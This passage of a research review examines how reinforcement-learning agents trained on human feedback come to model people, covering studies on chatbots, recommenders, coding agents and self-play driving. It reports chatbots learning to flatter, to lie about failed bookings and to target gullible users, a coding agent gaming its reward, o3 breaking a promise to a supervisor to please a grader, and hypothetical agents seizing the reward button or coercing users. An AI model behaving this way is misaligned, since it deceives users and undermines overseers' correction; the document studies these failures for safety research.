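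The method also requires somebody to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$. The simplest option is to record the person's preferences at the start and assume they stay the same. Designers can get a better estimate if they are able to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a default policy, but that takes a good model of the person. Designers who want an agent not to manipulate people may therefore end up building more human modelling into its training.

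### Correcting the reward

Silver and Sutton present the two-level scheme partly as a safety measure. In their example, if an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to use up the Earth's resources, signs of human concern would change the reward function before it used them up. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goals, there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. In a DeepMind podcast, Silver similarly described a system that understands people's signals of distress and happiness and adapts to them. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

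The argument for correction is reasonable in the health assistant example. After three months of praise, the user looks at the watch data, sees that nothing has improved, and gives the assistant a 2. The weight $w$ falls, and the assistant goes back to asking about the phone. The correction works because the user can see the sleep figures. If the assistant had told the user that the watch underestimates sleep, the user might never have given the bad rating.

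Byrnes thinks the plan fails for advanced agents. An agent whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes makes the same objection to Silver and Sutton's suggestion that feedback could be the overall objective.

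Byrnes argues that letting the user's feedback choose among reward functions doesn't help if every available function leads to dangerous behaviour. Suppose the upper level adjusts the weights on 100 measured quantities. If no combination of weights is safe, the system is searching what Byrnes calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and a better search method won't help.

Byrnes thinks that understanding people better doesn't solve this. If you see someone queueing for ice cream, you learn what they want and how to get ice cream, but that doesn't make you want what they want. Most people also have innate social drives that make them care about others. An RL agent would have such drives only if its reward function supplied them, and nobody knows how to write one that does. A model of mental states would let an agent recognise distress, as Silver hopes, but the agent's only reason to reduce that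 distress would be the effect on its reward.

Byrnes accepts that designers will be able to fix RL agents in the ordinary way for some time, by seeing what an agent does and changing the reward if they don't like it. This stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat the designers' intervention as another obstacle. Silver and Sutton's argument holds only if the corrections arrive before that point or have made the agent safe by then. Most of Byrnes's examples involve agents with far more power than a health assistant that can only send messages, so they are weak evidence about such an assistant. But Silver and Sutton want agents that act autonomously in the world for years, and they don't explain how users would keep correcting an agent that had learned to prevent correction.

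In the comments under the post, Byrnes discusses a simpler arrangement. A person holds a reward button and presses it only when sure that the agent's plan has worked, for example after money has arrived in a bank account and a waiting period has passed. This makes it much harder to earn reward with plans that merely sound good. A model of the evaluator would then be less useful for flattery, because the person is checking a fact. But Byrnes expects the arrangement to work only until the agent can seize the button.

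### Judging results and judging process

The bank balance is a result, but people can also judge how an agent reached a result. Shah and Garrabrant discussed in their 2021 conversation what feedback on results and feedback on methods each teach an agent about people.

When an agent designs batteries, a test rig can measure how much charge each design holds, and the result doesn't depend on who runs the test. If engineers also read the agent's reasoning and grade each step, their grades depend on which methods they learned as students, how long an argument they will follow and which explanations they find convincing. The agent can earn better grades by learning these things about the engineers, even though this doesn't improve its batteries.

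Garrabrant allowed for an exception if there is some core of good decision-making that people can use but can't write down, and that isn't specific to humans. If the engineers relied only on that core, their grades would contain little information about them. Garrabrant wasn't sure that such a core exists, and thought that overseeing another system requires more of people than using the core. Shah agreed that if the engineers relied on more than the core, their feedback on process would contain a great deal of information about humans, which the agent would pick up.

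This is why Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten while adding only 1% to a sales system's. Both guesses could be right even if the feedback added the same amount to each system. If it added 45 units of information, a physics system that started with 5 would end with ten times as much, while a sales system that started with 4,500 would gain 1%. Without such feedback, an agent that designs batteries might learn almost nothing about people, but a sales agent would still have to learn what persuades them, so judging it only by its results would do little to keep it ignorant of people.

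Silver and Sutton's preference for grounded rewards has an unintended advantage in physics and engineering. If instruments supply the reward and nobody grades the reasoning, the agent has little reason to learn a model of an evaluator.

The disadvantage is that nobody checks the reasoning. A rig that measures only charge would give the same reward to a safe battery and one that catches fire in its third year, but an engineer reading the design might notice the fault. Feedback on process is also central to some proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as *debate*, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah pointed out that people could run such schemes while judging only the results, but agreed that the schemes would then lose much of their purpose.

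Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about how much the supervision helps. Garrabrant thought that, with twenty years of effort, people might learn to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about humans. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models its overseers is cooperating with them or manipulating them. He thought feedback on process might bring a system somewhat closer to manipulation even in sales, where such feedback adds little information. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight and wanted more work on it, though he agreed that it is harder when the task is close to manipulating people.

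## What systems trained on user feedback have learned about users

In theory, a reward that depends on people's reactions gives an agent a reason to predict those reactions. Researchers and companies have trained many systems on such rewards, using simulated users, logs of real conversations and live products. The systems learned to do what earns a good reaction, and at least one learned to treat different people differently. It's harder to tell how much this training taught them about people, because nearly all of them began as language models.

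### A chatbot rewarded by simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, to earn high ratings from simulated users. In most experiments, a copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for the conversations.

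The chatbot was trained through repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, like a thumbs up or down. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad, so 160 conversations would give ten of each. Training made responses like the good ones more likely and responses like the bad ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

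| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it if they do | Leave out the risks |
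| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Llama had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

These results alone are weak evidence that a chatbot models its users. The lie about the booking works because the user doesn't know that the tool failed. A chatbot that models mental states could work that out, but one that never mentions errors would earn the same ratings. If every user rewards the same behaviour, a fixed habit is enough, without any prediction about the person the chatbot is talking to.

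### Different treatment for different users

Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users were *gameable*, meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

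Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the other 2%, who are gameable, rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9. A chatbot that always gives good advice averages 7.92, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else good advice averages 8.02, so telling the users apart raises the average rating by only 0.1.

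The different treatment is evidence of a response model. Before training, the chatbot gave appropriate advice to both kinds of user. During training, the profiles affected the reward only because users with different profiles reacted differently to the same advice. A chatbot that has learned to answer them differently must therefore contain information about those reactions. The information may be crude, since it only has to indicate which answer each kind of user will rate higher, not by how much. Because the reaction was a rating, this information is also a simple evaluator model.

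A chatbot can learn to exploit certain users by relying on a cue such as their favourite colour, without representing anything about what they believe or want. In a follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues, the two kinds of user profile differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, as shown by details such as a red stethoscope cover or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained chatbot more careful.

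In another version, the chatbot had no user profile, and both kinds of user opened the conversation the same way. Only their replies distinguished them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others, so it was using the replies but often misclassified users.

How sure the chatbot should be that a user is gameable depends on how common gameable users are. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. Suppose gameable users are four times as likely as others to send a certain reply. If half of all users are gameable, that reply raises the probability to 80%, which is enough. If only 2% of users are gameable, the same reply raises it to about 8%, and the chatbot would need a clue 59 times as common among gameable users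 as among others. The profiles in the 2% experiment gave a very clear clue. Williams and colleagues tested the other clues on a population that was half gameable, so their results don't establish that a chatbot would find rare gameable users from subtle signs.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained chatbot reason privately before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This reasoning might be how the chatbot reached its answers, or it might be a justification for answers that training had already made likely, so it doesn't settle what the chatbot represents either.

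Williams and colleagues simulated all of these users, since testing on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, though it can learn what raters like on average. A product's users, by contrast, reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation.

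### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was consistently the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Training could now reinforce a response only if it pleased the user and looked harmless to GPT-4o-mini, and the chatbot found responses that met both conditions.

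Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of users in training had been gameable, they scored no differently from the original. Extra safety training improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. If a response model changes the chatbot's behaviour only with certain users, a test that doesn't include those users can easily miss it.

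### Hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained chatbots on the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the designers deliberately built an evaluator model, a separate network that predicts the probability of a heart, and used its prediction as part of the reward. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the network's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave.

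Han and colleagues then compared three chatbots in a live test, with at least a million user messages for each. A chatbot trained with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These two chatbots had become more cheerful, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

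The share of the chatbots' responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The network had apparently learned that goodbyes and hearts occur together, but that doesn't mean an early goodbye makes users give a heart. An evaluator model can therefore predict average ratings very well and still be wrong about what causes them.

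OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

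Before the release, a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. The episode is good evidence that rewards from users can favour agreeable answers. It is weaker evidence that the model learned about individuals, because a chatbot can flatter everybody after learning only what users like on average. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

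### Accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do with its suggestions. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day and tries to predict a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

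$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The company releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and is ready for the next training step within two hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users did the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so most of the improvement came from holding back suggestions that users would have rejected.

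This requires a response model, and Jackson and colleagues presume that the network contains an estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%. But the estimate may depend far more on the code than on the programmer. For example, almost any programmer who has renamed a variable in one line would accept a suggestion to rename it in the next.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

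Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so the agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The first trick required learning about Cursor's data processing, not about people. The second involves talking to users, but it works because of how Cursor calculated the reward, even if users find the questions annoying. So even when a reward comes from people, an agent can find it easier to raise that reward by learning about something other than people.

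Cursor says it trains on real users because it's "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". Ineffable Intelligence may have the same difficulty if it uses simulation to train agents for work among people. A company that can't simulate its users well has a commercial reason to let its agents learn from them directly.

### Whole conversations as feedback

A thumbs up contains little information, but users also explain what they want. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) present learning from users as a core part of Silver and Sutton's era of experience. They studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the users' messages repeated a request with feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

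Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's past conversations into a short description of their preferences, such as a liking for statistics. They then trained a small Llama model in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote the answers users had complained about to address each complaint, and the Llama model was trained to favour the rewrite over the original. In the second, a reward model used the description of the user to score 64 possible answers to each request, and the Llama model was trained to favour the best over the worst.

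OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the resulting answers suited each user better than ChatGPT's original answers did. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won:

| Training | Without the user's description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 39.8 |
| Reward that ignores who the user is | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Reward based on the user's description | 61.0 | 62.3 |
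| Rewrites based on users' complaints | 54.6 | 62.5 |

In a small study with ten people, participants preferred both of the new versions to the untrained model in over 70% of comparisons.

Much of the apparent personalisation didn't come from learning about individuals. In the results without user descriptions, the reward based on those descriptions raised the score by 22.8 points, but a reward that ignored who the user was raised it by 14.5. Users' complaints alone were also a poor basis for training. Training on rewrites improved the overall user-based score by only 2.5 points without a filter to remove low-quality examples, compared with 23.4 with the filter.

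The descriptions are simple models of mental states, since they record what a person wants. But the researchers prompted a language model to write them, so they aren't evidence that feedback forces a system to form such models. Jin and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of conversations, and they expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users.

Two papers from March 2026 describe steps towards this. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains a language model directly on a user's next message, without a reward model or labels, by relying on the model's existing ability to learn from what it reads. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a cycle in which a deployed model gathers experience, trains on what it learned from that experience, and is deployed again to gather more. The feedback is text from the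 environment, such as error messages and descriptions of results, so the people in that experience may matter a lot or not at all, depending on the task.

### Models that reason about their graders

Much of today's RL on language models uses an automated *grader* instead of users to score answers. A model of a grader plays the same role in training as an evaluator model, and researchers have studied it more closely, but it isn't a model of a human.

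Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a stage of OpenAI o3's training that came before any safety training. Over this stage, the model reasoned more about how its work might be scored or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of answers mentioning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on tests of that kind. Longer reasoning didn't explain the general trend, which also appeared in tasks where reasoning length stayed about the same.

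A model that reasons about a grader may not act on that reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing what versions of o3 believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

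A version from late in the original training relied much more on its beliefs about the grader than an early version did. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. In another experiment on programming style, training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, though only from 2 to 15 in another.

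Højmark and colleagues gave the model beliefs about the grader as text. They found that RL had increased how much the model used such beliefs, but they did not show that RL taught the model what the grader wanted. The same uncertainty applies to most of the results about users.

### Taught by feedback or already there

A language model already contains a great deal of information about people, so training on feedback might teach it something new about them, or might only make it more likely to use what it already has.

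The main experiments by Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem, because the chatbot and most of its simulated users were copies of the same model. If that model could play a gullible gambler and rate advice from the gambler's point of view, the chatbot already had most of what it needed to predict those ratings. Williams and colleagues also note that it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots comes from RL and how much comes from the text they trained on.

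Simple feedback also carries too little information to teach a network a detailed model of humans. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on a million messages, a tenth of which had received hearts. Each label carries at most 0.47 bits on average, so together they carry at most about 470,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 10,000-word text file. That's enough to teach a network which of the many things it can already recognise go with a heart, but hardly enough to teach it what sympathy or sarcasm is. The conversations contain far more information, but they are human text, so a network that learns from them isn't learning from reactions alone.

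Cursor's agent also started from an existing model. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company built this version on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and trained it on more data with an emphasis on code before starting RL.

Still, Llama did learn some new facts from feedback. Its original training couldn't have shown that users who like red reward bad advice in one particular experiment, so it must have learned this from the ratings. It didn't need the ratings to learn what a red stethoscope cover is or how to encourage a gambler.

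Jin and colleagues' results fit the idea that training also increases the use of existing knowledge. Before Llama was trained on rewrites, giving it a description of the user raised its personalisation score by only 1.6 points. After training, the same kind of description raised the score by 7.9 points. The model could presumably already interpret the descriptions, but it had to learn to adapt its answers to them.

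Feedback can therefore teach agents that begin as language models particular facts about users and make them rely more on what they already know about people. These experiments can't establish how much an agent trained from scratch would learn from the same feedback. Such an agent would have trouble getting useful feedback in a conversation, because it would start out unable to write a sentence.

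### Recommenders that learn from clicks

A recommender system avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need language to act. It can choose among numbered videos and record which ones people click. If its designers give it no titles, descriptions or pretrained networks, anything it learns about people has to come from their behaviour. Such recommenders are the closest existing test of whether experience alone teaches a system about people.

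*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current user and their history with the system, the action is the choice of items to show, and the reward is the user's feedback. The transitions describe how a recommendation changes the state. The user is therefore almost the whole environment, so a world model for a recommender is a human model, whereas a factory agent's world model is mostly about machines.

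Even a simple recommender that predicts clicks from past clicks has a response model, because a click is a reaction to what the system showed. A system that plans further ahead may also gain by changing people, like the recommender that got more clicks by making users angrier. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studies this kind of incentive, using a model trained on records of users' past behaviour to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. In simulated experiments, the model estimated both the preferences and the users' responses to new recommenders well. This suggests that behaviour alone can contain enough information to predict how a recommender would influence people, at least simulated ones.

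A recommender can learn to influence its users even if its designers never intended it to. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of an online shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences to increase sales, at the customers' expense.

It is harder to show that a real recommender has learned to change users' interests than to show this in a simulation. Suppose users click on 10% of diet videos in December and 25% in January, after a recommender has shown them many such videos. The recommender may have changed their interests, but people also think about dieting in January. If the click rate of similar users who saw randomly chosen videos rose from 10% to 22%, the recommender accounts for only about 3 points of the 15-point increase. Researchers avoid this problem in a simulation because they write the rules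 by which preferences change, but the experiment then tests only whether a system can discover those rules, which real people may not follow.

The model in the 2022 study of preference shifts also learned from records of past recommendations, not from its own actions. It may therefore be wrong about how people would react to recommendations that no earlier system made.

Success at predicting clicks is also weak evidence that a recommender has learned more than a response model. A recommender might learn that people who watch videos about prams will want videos about teething a year later. It could do this by counting which videos follow which, without representing that these users were expecting a baby. A better test would be a user who watches pram videos to repair a pram for a neighbour. A person who knew the reason wouldn't recommend teething videos, but the recommender can't learn the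 reason unless it shows up in what people click.

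## Acting among people after training without them

The systems that learned from user feedback all trained with people or with programs imitating people. An agent trained only in simulation, as Ineffable Intelligence plans, might start work among people without having met any. During training, it would interact with copies of itself or other programs instead. The agent could still cope if those programs behave enough like people, or if the differences don't affect its reward.

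### Opposed interests and shared conventions

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. This is an *equilibrium* strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by switching. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. An agent that finds one through self-play doesn't need to know anything about the people it will face, which is why programs trained only against themselves can beat the best human players at chess and Go.

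When players share a goal, one player's mistakes can hurt the other. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an AI moves first and a human second. In the competitive game, the AI picks a move that earns it 3 points if the human replies well and 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns both players 8 points if the human replies well but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the human blunders.

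Partners can also fail without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an agent and a person walk towards each other in a corridor. Each keeps to their own left or their own right, and both score a point if they pass without bumping:

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

An agent trained by self-play will settle on one side by chance, and either side gives a perfect score against a copy of itself. But in a building where 90% of people keep right, an agent that learned to keep right scores 0.9 on average, while one that learned to keep left scores 0.1. The agent could not have learned which side people use from the rules or the reward. Without that information, the highest average score it can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin.

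The agent could do better by watching which side each person uses. Suppose it meets each person ten times and people never change sides. If it picks a side by coin toss at the first meeting and afterwards keeps to whichever side the person used last time, it averages 0.95, which is better than always keeping right. The agent can learn this rule before it meets any people if it trains with a mixture of left-keeping and right-keeping programs. Training only against copies of itself gives it no reason to learn the rule, because its partner always does the same thing.

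### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, the soup-making game that Mon-Williams and colleagues later used. Each soup takes three onions, and both cooks get 20 points when one of them delivers it. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then trained one imitation model on half the recordings and another on the rest. Some agents trained with the first model as a partner, and the second stood in for a human in the tests.

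Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to do even as well as a program that imitated people. Agents trained with the first human model did much better. With real people, these agents again did better than the self-play agents in most kitchens, but the difference was smaller, and the human model predicted real people much less accurately.

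In one failure, a self-play agent expects its human partner to play perfectly. The person is near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the agent stands by a pot that needs another onion. Swapping jobs would be most efficient, but the person is plainly about to pick up a dish. The agent assumes the person will turn round and fetch an onion, so it goes for a dish as well.

But a wrong model of the partner can also hurt performance. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well with an exact model of the partner, but with an inaccurate one it sometimes got stuck and scored far worse.

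Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a variety of artificial partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 saved versions. These no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

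In tests with a model of human play, this agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game. When the researchers removed the untrained and half-trained partners from training and kept all 32 fully trained ones, the pair delivered only 4.7. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with partners who play badly, not only with partners who follow different conventions.

Strouse and colleagues ran an online study in which 114 people played with agents from each training method. The agent trained with varied partners scored significantly higher than the self-play agents, and higher than an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred playing with it. This is good evidence that training with varied partners can replace human data in a small kitchen, but weaker evidence that human data is inferior, because the human model had learned from only half the recordings, which covered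 five games per kitchen.

Later work showed limits to this variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people in one kitchen followed several conventions, and that the convention ordinary self-play produces fit well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes many extra moves. Partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup, so an agent practised only with them spoils the person's plan. Adding more such partners would not introduce a preference that lowers the score.

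Researchers have since varied more than the partners' skill and conventions. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training, which searches for partners an agent handles badly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Its agents did better than earlier agents when paired with models of human players in the five original kitchens.

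### Diplomacy

Most dealings between people involve both shared and opposed interests, and so does Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe but need one another's help to get far. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and others trained Diplomacy agents without human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that self-play agents can develop shared conventions that transfer poorly to games with people. In a 2022 paper, Bakhtin and others penalized agents for straying from a model of human play, both during training and when searching for moves. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, agents with this kind of penalty coordinated better with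 people.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that learning in settings with mixed motives is still unsolved in general. Standard RL assumes that the environment keeps behaving the same way, but other players change their behavior as they learn. An agent also has to predict players who are predicting it. They show that an agent can sometimes shorten this chain of predictions by treating its own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will decide.

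An agent can predict another player by assuming it will do what the agent would do. This works best when the other player is a copy of the agent, so self-play gives the agent a reason to make that assumption. The assumption can be badly wrong when the other player is a person.

### Driving without human data

Driving provides the strongest evidence that agents can become competent in a human setting without human data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a network in a simulator called Gigaflow. Its simulated road users travelled 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

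Each simulated world contained up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. The simulator gave each one a random size, destination and set of reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network received the weights and destination of only the road user it was controlling, so it had to cope with others whose aims it couldn't observe.

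Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network on three public benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier systems on all of them, each of which had specialised in one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Other road users | Self-play network | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars and staged events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars, recorded pedestrians | 93.8 | 92.2 |
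| Waymax | Rule-based cars on paths that human drivers took | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

None of these road users was a live person. The Waymax cars follow routes that people drove, but a formula for keeping a safe gap sets their speed. The recorded pedestrians in nuPlan don't react to anything, and four of the network's 15 collisions there happened when a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way. So the benchmarks test whether the network can handle human roads and routes, but they are much weaker tests of how it would handle people who respond to it.

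The network also averaged 3 million km between incidents in a long simulation, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But all the other drivers in that simulation were copies of the network with their reward weights set for safety. Like a self-play agent's score with its own copy in Overcooked, this figure doesn't measure how well the network would drive among people.

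A separate benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The network scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings and 0.50 for a program that never moves anything. It had learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road much as people do. It matched human speeds less well, scoring 0.26 on that part of the test, while most systems trained on human driving scored above 0.4.

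### What the network learned about other drivers

The network's choices depend on what nearby drivers do. It turns left if an oncoming car yields and waits if it doesn't. It overtakes a car that stops unexpectedly, and briefly enters the oncoming lane to escape a car accelerating up behind it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users one at a time to see which affected its decisions. Removing some dangerous drivers changed its estimate of future reward but not its action, because it could do nothing about them.

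To drive like this, the network needs something like a response model, since whether it should pull out depends on whether the other car will brake. There is less reason to think it represents what a particular driver wants, because it has no memory and observes other road users' positions, sizes, headings and speeds at a single moment. It must treat a driver who has just run two red lights the same as one who has driven perfectly whenever their cars are in the same position and moving in the same way.

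An agent trained without people can still drive well among them, because keeping a gap and being ready to brake is usually safe whether the other driver is aggressive, distracted or lost. This caution doesn't help in Overcooked, because a cook who keeps out of everyone's way delivers nothing.

### What the designers supplied

Although the network never trained on human driving, its designers gave it a good deal of information about how people drive. The reward had nine terms, including a preference for driving in the designated direction and penalties for running red lights, leaving the road, reversing and accelerating uncomfortably. The maps marked every lane and the distance to the destination along it. In the corridor game, the equivalent would be telling the agent which side to keep to.

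The designers also made some drivers err as humans do. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. These drivers serve the same purpose as the half-trained cooks in Overcooked. The designers kept red lights to ten seconds or less so that agents that gave weight to obeying them would never gain by running them.

*SHRED* (2026) points out that some road users in Gigaflow were less realistic because everyone, including pedestrians, moved according to the same equations for a steered vehicle. *SHRED* instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians each their own way of moving and their own rewards, still without human demonstrations.

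Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show what can happen when the reward leaves out a convention. They trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it, but didn't reward it for yielding at the line where a side road meets a main road. In 63 tests, two cars controlled by the network approached such a junction on course to collide. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the one on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one test.

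The cars had learned to take turns by a convention unrelated to the road markings. This works as long as both drivers are copies of the same network. But a person on the main road expects the other car to wait, and whether this mismatch would cause a crash depends on how late the network can brake.

The network also had no specific reward for yielding to pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15% of tests. In most of the other tests, it steered behind them without stopping, which avoids a collision but would alarm many pedestrians.

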